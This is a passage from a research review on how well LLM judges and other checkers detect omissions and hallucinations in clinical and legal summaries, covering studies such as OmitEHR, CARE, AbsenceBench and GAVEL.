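They scored each judge in two ways. The first measure, the paired AUROC from *When Rubrics Fail*, compares the judge's scores for the two notes in a pair, and a result of 0.5 is chance. In real use, there is no correct version of the note to compare with, so the second measure takes notes one at a time. It reports the share of flawed notes that the judge flags and its false-alarm rate on the 112 correct notes.

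### How the judges did

Fox and colleagues tested eight simple judges, all running on the same GPT model. The judges covered every combination of what to check (support alone, or completeness too), how to answer and how often to ask. Their paired scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and from 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

Four of the eight had instructions to check only for support, so the omissions they missed hardly count as failures. The other four give a fairer comparison because they also had to look for missing information. They scored between 0.54 and 0.63 on omissions, and between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content.

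These four judges were of little use on single notes. The judge that did best in the paired test flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the correct notes. The version that gave a yes-or-no verdict flagged 42% of the notes with an omission, but 32% of the correct notes.

The high scores on added content do not seem to depend on how the researchers built their errors. The best judge also scored 0.83 on MEDEC, a separate set of clinical texts with errors labeled by physicians. No comparable outside set exists for omissions, so the omission results depend entirely on the new benchmark.

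### Remedies that did not work

Most of the attempted fixes made a judge flag more of both the flawed and the correct notes, or fewer of both. Asking about completeness, using a score and combining eight answers each raised the paired score on omissions by about 0.04 to 0.05 on average, but none of them enabled a judge to tell reliably whether a single note was complete.

Changing the wording of the judge's prompt helped slightly. The prompt for Composo's own judge contained the line "omissions are NOT errors". Replacing that line with an instruction to report omissions raised the detection rate for omissions from 16.4% to 25.6%, while simply deleting it lowered the rate to 13.1%. The judge wrongly flagged 12.1% of good notes with all three versions of the prompt. The replacement was the only wording change that caught more omissions with no measured drawback.

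The researchers also tried GEPA, a program that runs a prompt on examples, examines the mistakes and rewrites the prompt. One rewritten prompt's paired score was 5.2 points higher than the original's on the 20 consultations used to select it, but 2.3 points lower on 47 new ones. The apparent gain came from 8 pairs won and 3 lost, which could easily happen by chance. A team that tunes its own judge on a few dozen records could make the same mistake unless it keeps some records back for a final test.

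### Listing the facts first

With a list of facts, a checker can replace "is anything missing?" with specific questions such as "does the note mention the repeat chest scan?". MED-OMIT, a 2023 method for medical summaries, had already measured omissions this way. But a list alone does not make a usable checker. A simple version that checked about 62 facts per consultation scored 0.82 in the paired test on omissions. It also flagged 98.7% of the correct notes, because no normal note contains every detail.

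The method that Fox and colleagues designed adds a severity grade and works in four steps:

1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation.
2. A second pass removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the severity of the rest.
3. A model looks for each fact in the note and labels it fully present, partly present or absent.
4. The program flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

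In the last step, the program could instead flag notes with low coverage, but one missing fact out of 38 lowers coverage by less than 3 percentage points. On the 47 fresh consultations, average coverage was 95.3% for correct notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission. With the same verdicts and the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a cut-off on coverage caught 7.6% of the omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%.

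The second method uses a prompt that GEPA wrote in an early run. It tells the judge to list the transcript's facts and then check the note for each one. The prompt did poorly at first because the judges had no tokens for reasoning before they answered. With 12,000 reasoning tokens, they gave nearly all correct notes 10 out of 10, so the researchers could flag any note that scored lower. They ran the prompt three times and took the majority verdict.

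| | Four-step method | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flags | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Correct notes that it flags | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Critical omissions that it catches | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| What the reader gets | The missing fact and its severity | A score below 10 |
| Reported cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |

The single prompt catches more at a tenth of the cost, but it gives only a score, so a doctor who sees a low one has to reread the whole note against the transcript. The four-step method shows the doctor which fact to look for. However, invented claims do not reduce coverage, so the method needs a separate check for fabrication.

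Neither method can show that a note is complete. Suppose 300 of 1,000 notes have an omission. At these rates, the four-step method would flag 74 of those 300 and 19 of the other 700. About 80% of its flags would be right, so they would be worth reading. But 226 of the 907 notes it passed would still have an omission, so a pass would lower the risk of an omission only from 30% to 25%. A pass from the single prompt would lower it to 22%.

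One experiment suggests why checking each fact separately helps. Researchers gave a plain judge the list of facts but still asked it for one overall score, and its paired score on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.634. A simpler version of the four-step method, without severity grades, reached 0.786. The list therefore accounts for about 30% of the gain [(0.634 − 0.570) / (0.786 − 0.570)], and most of the rest seems to come from judging each fact separately.

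The evaluation may be circular because the researchers built both their test and their method by listing facts from transcripts, partly with the same models. They answer that the simple 62-fact version did about as well in the paired test with different prompts and with another model listing the facts. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the four-step method and the best plain judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the four-step method on all ten. That physician was one of the authors, so an outside review would be more convincing.

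### Facts that survive somewhere else

Both methods fail when a fact appears twice in the note and only the main statement is removed. The four-step method caught none of these 57 cases. The single prompt caught four, or 7%, which is about as often as it flags correct notes by mistake.

The four-step method checks whether the fact is in the note, and it is. In 55 of the 61 restatement pairs in the full set, the surviving mention was under a different heading. For example, an examination finding might be missing from the examination section but still mentioned in the doctor's assessment.

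Some clinicians would say such a note has no omission, and these cases lose the least information. In 37 of the 61, the surviving mention was in the assessment and plan, where a careful reader could find it. But a colleague who reads only the examination section would get the wrong impression. Fox and colleagues suggest checking coverage section by section, which would reclassify these cases as misplaced text, but they have not tested this.

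### Why missing text is hard to notice

Fox and colleagues think that an open-ended question about omissions gives a judge nothing to examine, because a missing fact leaves no text in the summary. When a summary contains a false claim, the judge can compare that claim with the transcript.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap outside medicine. The researchers removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, gave 14 language models both versions, and asked which lines were missing. A short program can do this perfectly, but the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached an average F1 of 71%. Three of the models also tried to find lines that the researchers had inserted. On poems, all three scored about 99% at this, but between 30% and 74% at finding missing lines.

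Fu and colleagues' explanation involves attention, the mechanism by which most language models weigh the relative importance of parts of a text. A model can attend to an inserted line but has nothing to attend to when a line is deleted. To test this, they put a marker wherever they had removed a line. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 67% to 83%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40% to 62%. These gains fit the explanation but do not prove it, because a marker also shows where to look, which would help a human reader too. In a real summary, nobody could place the markers without already knowing what was missing.

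The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. If that carries over to summaries, a single lost fact in an otherwise good summary would be especially hard to spot. But these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the task involves exact deletions, whereas a summary rewords nearly everything.

### How far the findings extend

The plain judges in the main test had no reasoning budget and could write at most 1,024 tokens. With a large reasoning budget, one plain judge's paired score on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.670, which closed almost half the gap to the simpler list-based method's 0.786. The same budget added almost nothing to the score with a carefully written prompt containing eight worked examples.

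The choice of model also matters. When Fox and colleagues gave two of the plain prompts to a Gemini model, it still did far better on added and altered content (0.95 and 0.96) than on omissions (0.55 and 0.68). But the better prompt, which asked one plain question, caught 19% to 21% of single notes with an omission, with false alarms of 1% to 4%. That is close to the four-step method's result on the GPT model. The Gemini model could not run without reasoning, so the improvement may come from the reasoning, the model or both. Both model families were worse at detecting missing content than added content, but the finding that a plain judge is useless on single notes applies only to the GPT model with reasoning turned off.

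The cut-offs did not carry over to real products either. On 261 notes from the three commercial scribes in the companion audit, the four-step method flagged 52% of the notes with a confirmed omission, but also 22% of those the audit had cleared. The single prompt flagged 85% and 44%, respectively. Some of the cleared notes probably had omissions that the audit missed, so the true false-alarm rates may be lower. After the researchers reset its cut-off, the single prompt caught 32% of the notes with omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The best plain judge caught 30%, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. The difference between the two was much smaller than on the constructed notes. A hospital using any of these checkers would have to set the cut-off on notes from its own system.

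### Evidence from other groups

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM judges on a related task, spotting chatbot answers to medical questions that lacked something a patient needed to know. Across three kinds of scoring instructions and three models, AUC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen complete answer above an incomplete one, ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. Using the judges' scores, clinicians would still have had to review at least 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

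Better prompts mostly made the judges stricter. On one dataset, adding worked examples and an instruction to search for gaps raised the F1 score of Llama 3.3 70B from 0.42 to 0.75, but its AUC barely changed, from 0.65 to 0.64. A developer who looked only at F1 would have thought the judge had greatly improved.

Even when a judge and the clinicians both called an answer incomplete, they often disagreed about what was missing. They fully agreed in only 24.6% of these cases and named entirely different gaps in 30.2%. For one answer about exercise in pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge wanted advice on when to stop and seek care. A program that rewrote answers to address the judge's complaints could make them longer and still leave out the danger the clinician identified.

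This task is harder in one way than checking a summary, because the judge has no record to compare with and must know what a good answer would contain. The comparison of reasons also relied on a model, GPT-5 Mini, to decide whether two explanations matched. Still, DeLucia and colleagues work at Johns Hopkins University and used different data, so their results make it less likely that the weakness comes from Composo's benchmark.

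Britain's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has reached a similar practical conclusion. Its testing programme included Safe Summarisation, an NHS England tool that drafts summaries of hospital stays. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) calls LLM judging "insufficient as a sole assurance mechanism" and says that automatic measures, including those for support and coverage, cannot replace calibration by clinicians. This criticism applies to LLM judges in general, not only to how they handle omissions.

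According to NHS England's account in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), the tool's model first copies relevant quotes from the clinical notes, and further calls to a model turn the quotes into a summary. Software checks that each quote matches the notes word for word. This catches invented quotes but not omissions. If the model never copies the line about the repeat chest scan, the quotes it did copy will still pass. The tool also lists points for the clinician to check and displays the original notes beside the summary.

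### From a consultation to a chart

Each note in the benchmark covers a single consultation with a few dozen important facts. A good note should include most of them, so an absent fact is often an error. In a summary of a whole hospital chart, most facts marked "absent" would have been left out correctly.

The problem already appears in short notes. When Fox and colleagues widened the four-step method to flag missing supporting facts as well as critical ones, detection rose from 24.6% to 59.0%, but the method also flagged 35.7% of the correct notes. A long chart would have far more supporting facts, and the method's accuracy would depend on how well it identified the critical ones.

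## Finding the omissions that matter in a long patient record

A checker has to judge each sentence in a long chart for importance (whether it belongs in the summary) and coverage (whether the summary already includes its content). An omission is an important sentence that the summary does not cover, such as the plan for a repeat chest scan in the hospital stay example. The omeprazole prescription is not an omission because the summary includes it. The summary does leave out a nurse's remark that the patient slept well, but that remark is unimportant.

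A model can judge whether the summary covers a sentence from the record by comparing the two directly. Judging whether the sentence is important is harder, because there is no text to compare it against. A judge asked the open-ended question "is anything missing?" has to decide both at once.

Doctors who use chart summaries seem to notice omissions more than inventions. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) collected 147 sets of comments from ten physicians on summaries produced inside their hospital's record system. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), which presents an omission checker of the same name, counts 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations mentioned in those comments. One of the hallucinations, which this report would call a contradiction, was "severe" aortic stenosis where the chart had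 "moderate".

### Ways to estimate importance

The method that needs the least computation, EmbedKDECheck (Oukelmoun and colleagues, 2025), doesn't account for importance. It turns the record and the summary into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when two passages have similar meanings. It then estimates how densely the summary's embeddings are packed in each region and flags parts of the record that have few of them nearby. It could flag a nurse's remark about sleep as readily as a chest scan.

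Text similarity can also be a poor guide to coverage. Bedi and colleagues tried replacing the LLM judge in CARE with embeddings from BERT, an older and much smaller language model, for the coverage judgment only. To meet the same limit on missed omissions, the checker had to show reviewers 64.8% of the sentences in consultation transcripts, compared with 29.3% with the LLM judge. A newer embedding model might do better.

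CARE prompts a model to rate the importance of every sentence in the record. This needs no training data, but the model must process the whole record for each new summary. On sets of hospital notes averaging 359 sentences, CARE cost $0.87 per summary, including $0.72 for importance scoring. *MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) instead rates each fact by its effect on a simulated diagnosis.

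OmitEHR learns what matters from the facts that clinicians included in their own summaries. Hospitals already have decades of examples, because they store discharge summaries alongside the notes that the writers had available.

### Learning from past discharge summaries

Lin and colleagues at Stanford studied 5,000 internal medicine admissions from one academic medical center. They used GPT-5-mini to compare all 2.9 million sentences in the notes from these stays with the brief hospital course that a clinician wrote at the end of each stay. The model labeled 5.9% of the sentences as stating something the clinician had also stated. It labeled another 30.5% as indirectly related, for example because they gave the method or timing of an event that the clinician mentioned. The researchers counted both groups as important. The labeling cost about $678.

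These labels are rough. Two clinicians who labeled 300 of the sentences agreed with each other on 81% and with GPT-5-mini on about 70%. But when both clinicians disagreed with the model, a third annotator chose the model's label in 26 of 58 cases, so many of the disputed sentences were probably borderline.

The researchers then trained a ranking model to predict the labels from the notes alone. It represents each sentence using BioClinRoBERTa, a small language model trained on biomedical and clinical text, along with details such as the section heading, the time since admission and how often the sentence recurs. Adding a stage that lets a sentence's score depend on the other sentences in the admission helped very little.

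On 750 held-out admissions, OmitEHR ranked an important sentence above an unimportant one from the same admission about 83% of the time (AUROC 0.828). Sentence length alone scored 0.593, a simple classifier based on word use 0.767, and GPT-5-mini, prompted to estimate importance, 0.806. This test gives OmitEHR an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of labels. Against clinicians' labels on the 300 sentences, GPT-5-mini scored higher than OmitEHR (0.857 against 0.820), though a gap that size could be chance.

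For a new summary, OmitEHR ranks every sentence in the notes, removes exact duplicates and keeps no more than the top 100, however long the chart is. An LLM judge checks whether the summary covers each of these sentences, and those it doesn't cover become candidate omissions. The whole process took less than 20 seconds on average. It cost about 3 cents per summary with GPT-5-mini as the judge and 13 cents with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A pipeline that also used the judge LLM to rate importance cost 5.6 to 6.7 times as much.

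The cut at 100 also limits what OmitEHR can find, because the top 100 contained about 52% of the sentences labeled important. Even a perfect ranking would miss many, since the average test admission had about 220 such sentences. Keeping 400 would raise the share to 92% but give the judge up to four times as many sentences to check. Many of the missed sentences may matter little, since most of the "important" ones were only indirectly related to the clinician's account. When Lin and colleagues retrained the model to find only directly stated facts, its top 100 contained 78.5% of them.

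### What clinicians confirmed

The more useful test is whether doctors agree that the candidate omissions are real. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a hospital course for each of 25 admissions, and OmitEHR and an all-LLM pipeline each supplied its ten highest-ranked candidates. Two board-certified clinicians independently reviewed the candidates in a blinded comparison, with access to the full notes.

| | OmitEHR | All-LLM pipeline |
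|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 250 | 250 |
| At least one clinician confirmed | 141 (56.4%) | 83 (33.2%) |
| Both clinicians confirmed | 71 (28.4%) | 17 (6.8%) |
| Admissions with an omission that both confirmed | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |
| First-ranked candidates that at least one confirmed | 48% | 52% |

OmitEHR's top-ranked candidates were no better than the all-LLM pipeline's. OmitEHR led overall because the pipeline's candidates got worse quickly further down the list. A doctor with time to check only one sentence would find the two about equally useful.

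The comparison is weaker evidence about prompted models in general, because the all-LLM pipeline used GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, to rate importance. For background, the model received only the first 40,000 characters of the notes and the sentences next to the ones it was rating. A stronger model that read the whole chart might close some of the gap.

The count of 141 is also generous, because the two clinicians disagreed about 70 of those candidates. Each candidate came with a model-written explanation of what the hospital course did not state, which may have nudged the reviewers toward confirming the candidate. The researchers included no decoys, such as sentences that the summary already covered, so nobody knows how often the reviewers would have confirmed a false candidate.

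The review measured precision, the share of candidates that were real omissions, but not how many omissions OmitEHR missed. Clinicians would have had to read each record in full, about 580 sentences per admission, to find that out.

### When past summaries left things out too

A model trained on past summaries learns what clinicians included, which may differ from what they should have included. Fox and colleagues compared clinicians' notes with the consultations themselves and found gaps in the notes.

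Occasional omissions should do little damage. If most doctors mention a stomach bleed and a few forget, the model still learns that stomach bleeds belong in the summary. Omissions that most doctors share are a bigger problem. If doctors at a hospital rarely mention that a patient now walks with a frame, the model will rank such sentences too low for reviewers to see. The clinicians who confirmed OmitEHR's candidates could not have exposed this problem, because they saw only sentences that the model had ranked highly.

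The type of summary used for training also affects how a model ranks omissions. A brief hospital course usually leaves out follow-up appointments because they go in another section of the discharge summary. A model trained on brief hospital courses might therefore rank the repeat chest scan low even if every doctor had recorded it in the right place. A hospital that wants to check whole discharge summaries would need to train the model on them.

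Clinicians' past summaries may still be a better guide to what matters than a model's current drafts. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared physicians' and models' narratives for 100 admissions at the University of California, San Francisco. The models' narratives were more concise but less comprehensive, according to JUCM, an urgent care journal. If clinicians include more of what matters, their summaries can help to find gaps in a model's draft, even though those summaries have gaps too.

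A better safeguard is to test summaries against the full chart. In *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, a study in newborn intensive care, an automatic evaluator scores the clinician's and the model's summaries separately against the full record, using a rubric that clinicians designed. The study sorts the failures of both into omissions, unsupported assertions and contradictions. A hospital could use the same approach to find the kinds of facts its doctors tend to leave out, then add those to the training labels.

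### How CARE limits missed errors

A ranked list gives no indication of how many omissions lie below the cut. CARE, from an overlapping Stanford team, addresses this by letting a hospital choose a limit on missed errors and then setting cut-offs to meet it:

1. GPT-5 labels a sample of the hospital's own records and summaries. It marks which summary sentences have support, which record sentences are important and which of those the summary covers. A human-written summary guides its judgments of importance.
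2. GPT-5-mini, a cheaper model, scores the same sentences without seeing the human-written summary.
3. A program compares the scores with the labels and chooses the cut-offs.
4. For each new summary, GPT-5-mini scores the sentences again. CARE highlights summary sentences with low support in red, and record sentences with high importance and low coverage in blue.

The limits for hallucinations and omissions are separate, and the main tests set both at 15%. For hallucinations, the limit applies to the share of documents that contain at least one hallucinated sentence CARE did not flag. The program chooses the cut-off by conformal risk control, a statistical method that works as follows. For each possible cut-off, it counts the sample documents in which a hallucination escapes. If this happens in *k* of *n* documents, the cut-off is acceptable when

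(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 0.15

With 350 documents, *k* can be at most 51. The added 1 in the numerator counts the next document as a failure, in case the sample had unusually few failures. The program then picks the acceptable cut-off that produces the fewest flags.

If new documents resemble the sample, the method guarantees that the chance of an unflagged hallucination in the next one is at most 15%, averaged over the samples a hospital might have drawn. This holds however bad the judge is, because a bad judge leads to more flags. With Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that can run on a hospital's own computers, CARE met the limit only by flagging every sentence of every summary.

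For omissions, the limit applies to the average share of a document's omissions that CARE fails to show the reviewer. The guarantee is also stronger, with 95% confidence that the chosen cut-offs meet the limit.

### Why the two omission cut-offs go together

CARE shows a record sentence only if it passes both an importance cut-off and a coverage cut-off. Suppose a hospital is willing to lose 15% of omissions and sets the importance cut-off first, so that this cut-off alone loses 15 of every 100. If the coverage cut-off then removes 30 of the remaining 85, the total loss is 45%. When Bedi and colleagues set the cut-offs this way, the average loss was between 18.8% and 49.8%, over the limit on all five of their datasets.

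Using importance alone would keep to the limit, but reviewers would also have to read every important sentence that the summary already covers. On consultation transcripts this nearly doubled the share of sentences they had to read, from 29.3% to 57.3%.

CARE therefore tests pairs of cut-offs using Learn-Then-Test. It orders a fixed grid of 441 pairs, starting with those that let the most sentences through. For each pair, it tests whether the sample rules out an average loss above 15%, and it stops at the first pair that fails. Of the pairs that passed, it uses the one that shows reviewers the fewest sentences. The order has to be fixed in advance because a program that picked the pair with the best results out of 441 would often pick one whose results were good only by chance.

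The test needs at least 19 labeled documents. Even if no omission escapes in any of *n* documents, the p-value against a true loss of 15% can be no lower than 0.85^n, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 19, where it is 4.6%. With fewer documents, CARE shows the whole record.

Across 100 random splits of each dataset, average losses stayed within the limit for both kinds of error. CARE flagged 83% to 95% of the hallucinations and 89% to 92% of the omissions.

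### What the guarantee leaves out

The omission limit is an average, so it does not protect each patient. In a document with 20 omissions, two or three can go unshown without exceeding the limit. On the three datasets with the longest records, at least one omission went unshown in 56% to 94% of documents. Like F1, the calculation also weights every omission in a document equally, however dangerous it is.

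The errors were also defined by GPT-5's labels. Two clinicians labeled 46 of the documents, and by their labels CARE flagged 88% of hallucinated sentences. It was less reliable at catching omissions. On consultation transcripts, it missed 6.7% of the omissions that one clinician identified but 21.0% of those that the other did, which is well over the limit. These figures are imprecise because there were only 15 such transcripts.

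GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini may also miss the same errors. If the labeler and the judge both accept a false claim, calibration records no error and the limit appears to hold. In a simulation of this problem, the share of hospital-note documents with an unflagged hallucination rose to 27%. A hospital can avoid this problem by calibrating on labels from its own clinicians.

Finally, the guarantee no longer holds when the documents change. Cut-offs set on the shorter hospital records let hallucinations through in 17.5% of the longer ones. A new summarizer, ward or note template would each be a reason to recalibrate.

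### Compression and the cost of review

Bedi and colleagues' full results show how the errors, and the reading needed to catch omissions, vary with compression.

| Source text | Compression | Important sentences omitted | Summary sentences hallucinated | Source sentences a reviewer must read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology findings | 1.6-fold | 9.3% | 6.6% | 26.4% |
| Consultation transcripts | 1.8-fold | 11.4% | 4.4% | 29.3% |
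| Hospital-course records | 6.7-fold | 48.6% | 6.1% | 62.0% |
| Sets of hospital notes | 10.0-fold | 61.0% | 8.5% | 65.7% |
| Biomedical articles | 12.9-fold | 43.5% | 4.4% | 72.2% |

Omissions rose more than fivefold from the consultation transcripts to the sets of hospital notes, and hallucinations about doubled. The biomedical articles, which were compressed the most, did not fit this pattern for either kind of error.

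The paper gives the omission figures as rates per sentence, but they appear to be shares of the important sentences only. The 48.6% for hospital-course records matches the share of important sentences that GPT-5 marked as omissions in the sample clinicians also labeled. Those omissions made up only 15% of all sentences in that sample.

Boll, Boll and colleagues (2025), in *DistillNote*, separated compression from the type of text by shortening the same notes to different lengths. They took 64,734 hospital admission notes averaging 412 words and had models write summaries averaging 262, 195 and 87 words. They then trained models to predict heart failure from each version. Average AUROC was 0.939 with the full notes and 0.927, 0.921 and 0.900 with the summaries. (The abstract calls the shortest summaries about 20 times smaller, but by these word counts they are a little under five times smaller.)

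So each step lost some information, but not much. Heart failure is an easy test, though, because evidence of it appears throughout a note, in the symptoms, drugs and examination. A summary can drop several of these and still support the prediction, whereas a plan for a repeat chest scan may appear only once. An LLM judge rated the shortest summaries the most factual, while clinicians preferred the longest ones for relevance in 9 of 12 comparisons. This fits the results from CARE's datasets, where compression affected omissions more than invented content.

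The length of the record may matter less than the kind of notes in it. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, total note length had almost no correlation with how complete the models' summaries were. Longer progress notes, the running updates that doctors write during a stay, were weakly correlated with less complete summaries.

Meeting CARE's limit on omissions requires a lot of reading when records are long. On the three most compressed datasets, a reviewer has to read 62% to 72% of the source, which is 236 of 359 sentences for the average set of hospital notes. Only about 22% of the sentences surfaced in hospital-course records would be omissions, assuming that 15.4% of all sentences are omissions and that CARE surfaces 62% of the sentences and 89.5% of the omissions (0.895 × 0.154 / 0.62).

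This burden arises mainly because the judge's scores do not separate omissions well from other sentences. The statistical guarantee adds little to it. On the same three datasets, a version that picked the best-looking cut-offs with no guarantee reduced the reading by only 7% to 8%. Better importance scores, perhaps from a ranking model like OmitEHR's, would shorten the list without weakening the limit, but neither paper tests the combination.

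### Reviews with and without the flags

Bedi and colleagues also tested whether CARE helps reviewers. Three clinicians did 75 reviews of consultation and hospital-course summaries, 37 with CARE's flags and 38 without. They highlighted important content missing from the summary, then edited the summary. They found 79.0% of the omissions that GPT-5 had labeled when they had the flags, compared with 50.4% when they didn't. The average review took about 11 minutes either way.

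The 79.0% includes every omission that CARE flagged, whether or not the clinician acted on it. Clinicians' own highlights covered 60.3% of omissions with the flags and 50.4% without them, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The three clinicians also varied widely around the average. Without flags, one found 70% of the omissions and another found 20%.

The edited summaries show no benefit from CARE's flags. When GPT-5 checked 70 of them, editing had reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points both with and without flags. By GPT-5's labels, 17.7% of the flags pointed to a real omission, compared with 15.2% of the clinicians' own highlights. The clinicians were co-authors of the paper, and the flags came from an earlier version of CARE, so a trial with outside reviewers could turn out differently. It would need to measure what is still missing after the doctor finishes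 editing.

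## Scoring summaries of court files against an expert checklist

A lawsuit can produce dozens of documents, and summarizing them means working out which motions, rulings and agreements matter. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) tested 12 language models on this task. It used 100 civil-rights cases from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a website that publishes US court documents alongside summaries by legal experts, who spend one to four hours on each summary. The files ran from about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens, with 20 cases at each of five lengths. One file of 14 documents was about as long as five novels. Of the 100 cases, 83 began in 2025, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training.

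### How the checklist works

The expert-designed checklist has 26 items, including the filing date, the parties, the judge's name, court rulings, related cases and settlement terms. The prompt gave the models the full list of items to include and asked them not to make the summary too long.

To score a summary, an LLM lists the values that the model's summary and the expert's summary give for each item, then compares the two lists. For an item with a single value, the model's summary scores 1 if the two values mean the same thing, 0.5 if one contains the other, and 0 if they differ. For example, if the expert's summary gives the filing date as March 4, 2025 and the model's gives only March 2025, the model's summary scores 0.5.

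Most items have several values. Suppose prisoners sue a county jail over its medical care, and the expert lists four settlement terms: the county will hire two nurses, screen new arrivals within 24 hours, set up a complaints procedure and pay $400,000 in legal fees. The model's summary has the nurses and the screening, and adds that the county will install cameras. Two values match, so

precision = 2/3 = 0.67

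recall = 2/4 = 0.50

F1 = 2 × 2 / (3 + 4) = 0.57

The program pools the values from all 26 items to compute the overall checklist score, so an item with ten values counts ten times as much as an item with one.

Of the expert summaries, 78% included facts that the checklist doesn't cover, 6.8 on average, such as a case being closed. Dou and colleagues score these facts separately. The best model, GPT-4.1, got only 17.3 out of 100, but a low score is to be expected because the prompt asked for the checklist items and not for these facts.

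A third score measures how closely the writing style resembles the expert's and makes up 10% of the total. The LLMs the researchers tried as style judges barely agreed with human raters (the highest kappa was 0.16), so the checklist scores are more informative than the total.

### What the models left out

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the checklist, with a precision of 66.6% and a recall of 55.3%. For ten of the 12 models, precision exceeded recall by about 10 points or more. Dou and colleagues conclude that current models are more likely to omit key information than to hallucinate.

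Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always got the filing date right, scoring 0.97 out of 1, but it scored 0.12 or less on three settlement items. The five best models all scored below 0.2 on related cases, settlements and court-appointed monitors. Parties' names recur throughout a file, whereas a settlement usually appears only near the end. The settlement scores are rough estimates, though, because only eight of the 100 cases had settlement terms.

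Some of the lost points come from the scoring itself. When three people listed the checklist values in the same expert summary, their lists matched with an average score of 83.6. The best open model's lists matched the human ones with a score of 69.2. Even an excellent summary would therefore probably score well below 100, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries are better than its checklist F1 of 59.1 suggests.

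### Does omission outweigh invention?

The gap between precision and recall is weaker evidence than it seems. Both have the same numerator, the number of matching values. Precision divides it by the number of values in the model's summary, and recall divides it by the number in the expert's. So

precision / recall = values in the expert's summary / values in the model's summary

Precision is higher than recall whenever the model lists fewer values than the expert, whether or not any of the model's values are invented. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the ratio of precision to recall is 66.6/55.3, or about 1.2, which suggests that the experts listed roughly 20% more values than the model.

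Summary length explains much of this. The experts wrote almost three times as much about the longest files as about the shortest, while the models' summaries grew far less or shrank.

| | Words, 32K files | Precision | Recall | Words, 512K files | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 470 | – | – | 1,339 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 405 | 63.4 | 63.6 | 560 | 68.1 | 47.9 |
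| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 543 | 52.9 | 64.6 | 536 | 59.9 | 50.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 584 | 60.9 | 57.5 | 767 | 62.0 | 39.8 |
| GPT-5 | 960 | 46.8 | 62.6 | 840 | 63.1 | 50.7 |

On the shortest files, five of the six proprietary models had recall at least as high as precision, so by the study's measure they added at least as much as they left out. On the longest files, all six had lower recall than precision. A 560-word summary can't include everything in a 1,339-word one, and the models had instructions to be brief.

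Dou and colleagues found almost no correlation between a summary's length and its total score among the proprietary models (r = −0.11). Length could still affect omissions, because a longer summary tends to have higher recall and lower precision, and the two effects can cancel out in a combined score.

Low precision doesn't necessarily mean that the model invented something either, because precision compares its summary with the expert's summary, not with the court file. If the cameras are part of the jail settlement and the expert left them out, precision is still 0.67. In one of the study's examples, immigration authorities held a Palestinian woman in Texas. The expert's summary stops at July 1, 2025. The summaries from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both include a later order, dated July 16, that sent the matter back to a magistrate judge. The scoring would count that order against them, although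 it probably came from the file.

Dou and colleagues' display of another case has a similar problem. A model working directly from the documents found that each side would pay its own legal fees. The display labels this "Hallucination" because the expert's summary had no settlement terms.

If many of the unmatched values are true, the models invent less than their precision suggests. Omission probably outweighs invention on long files, but nobody can tell by how much without checking the unmatched values against the court documents. Contradictions complicate the comparison further because naming the wrong judge, for example, lowers both precision and recall.

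### What happens as the file gets longer

Three of the models can read a million tokens, so they received even the longest files whole. Their total scores fell by 4 to 11 points between the shortest and longest files. Recall fell, while precision held steady or rose. Some of the drop in recall reflects the experts' longer summaries, which set a higher standard.

GPT-5's total score rose slightly instead. On the shortest files, it wrote about twice as much as the experts, so many of its facts had no match. On the longest files, it wrote less than the experts, and its precision rose by 16 points while its recall fell by 12.

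The open models' scores fell further, but none could read the longest files in full. The researchers cut text from the end of each document until the file fitted. Gemma3 27B's recall fell from 50.2% to 24.1%, and the missing text must account for part of the drop.

### Reading the file in pieces

Dou and colleagues also had models read each file 16,000 tokens at a time, in date order, while keeping a running list of values for each checklist item. Average recall was 28.2 points higher than in the summaries by the five best proprietary models. The difference was largest for related cases (45.9 points) and settlements (36.6).

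Models can therefore find many of the facts that their summaries leave out. But the running list had no length limit, so a summary written from it might still leave them out.

The piece-by-piece method also added many entries that the expert's summary lacked. In a test on 40 cases, it did so for 188 of 1,040 items, compared with 107 for GPT-4.1 reading the whole file at once. It left blank only 15 items that the expert had filled in, while GPT-4.1 left 49 blank. Dou and colleagues attribute the extra entries to wrong values that stay on the list as the model reads on, though some of these entries may be facts the expert chose to leave out.

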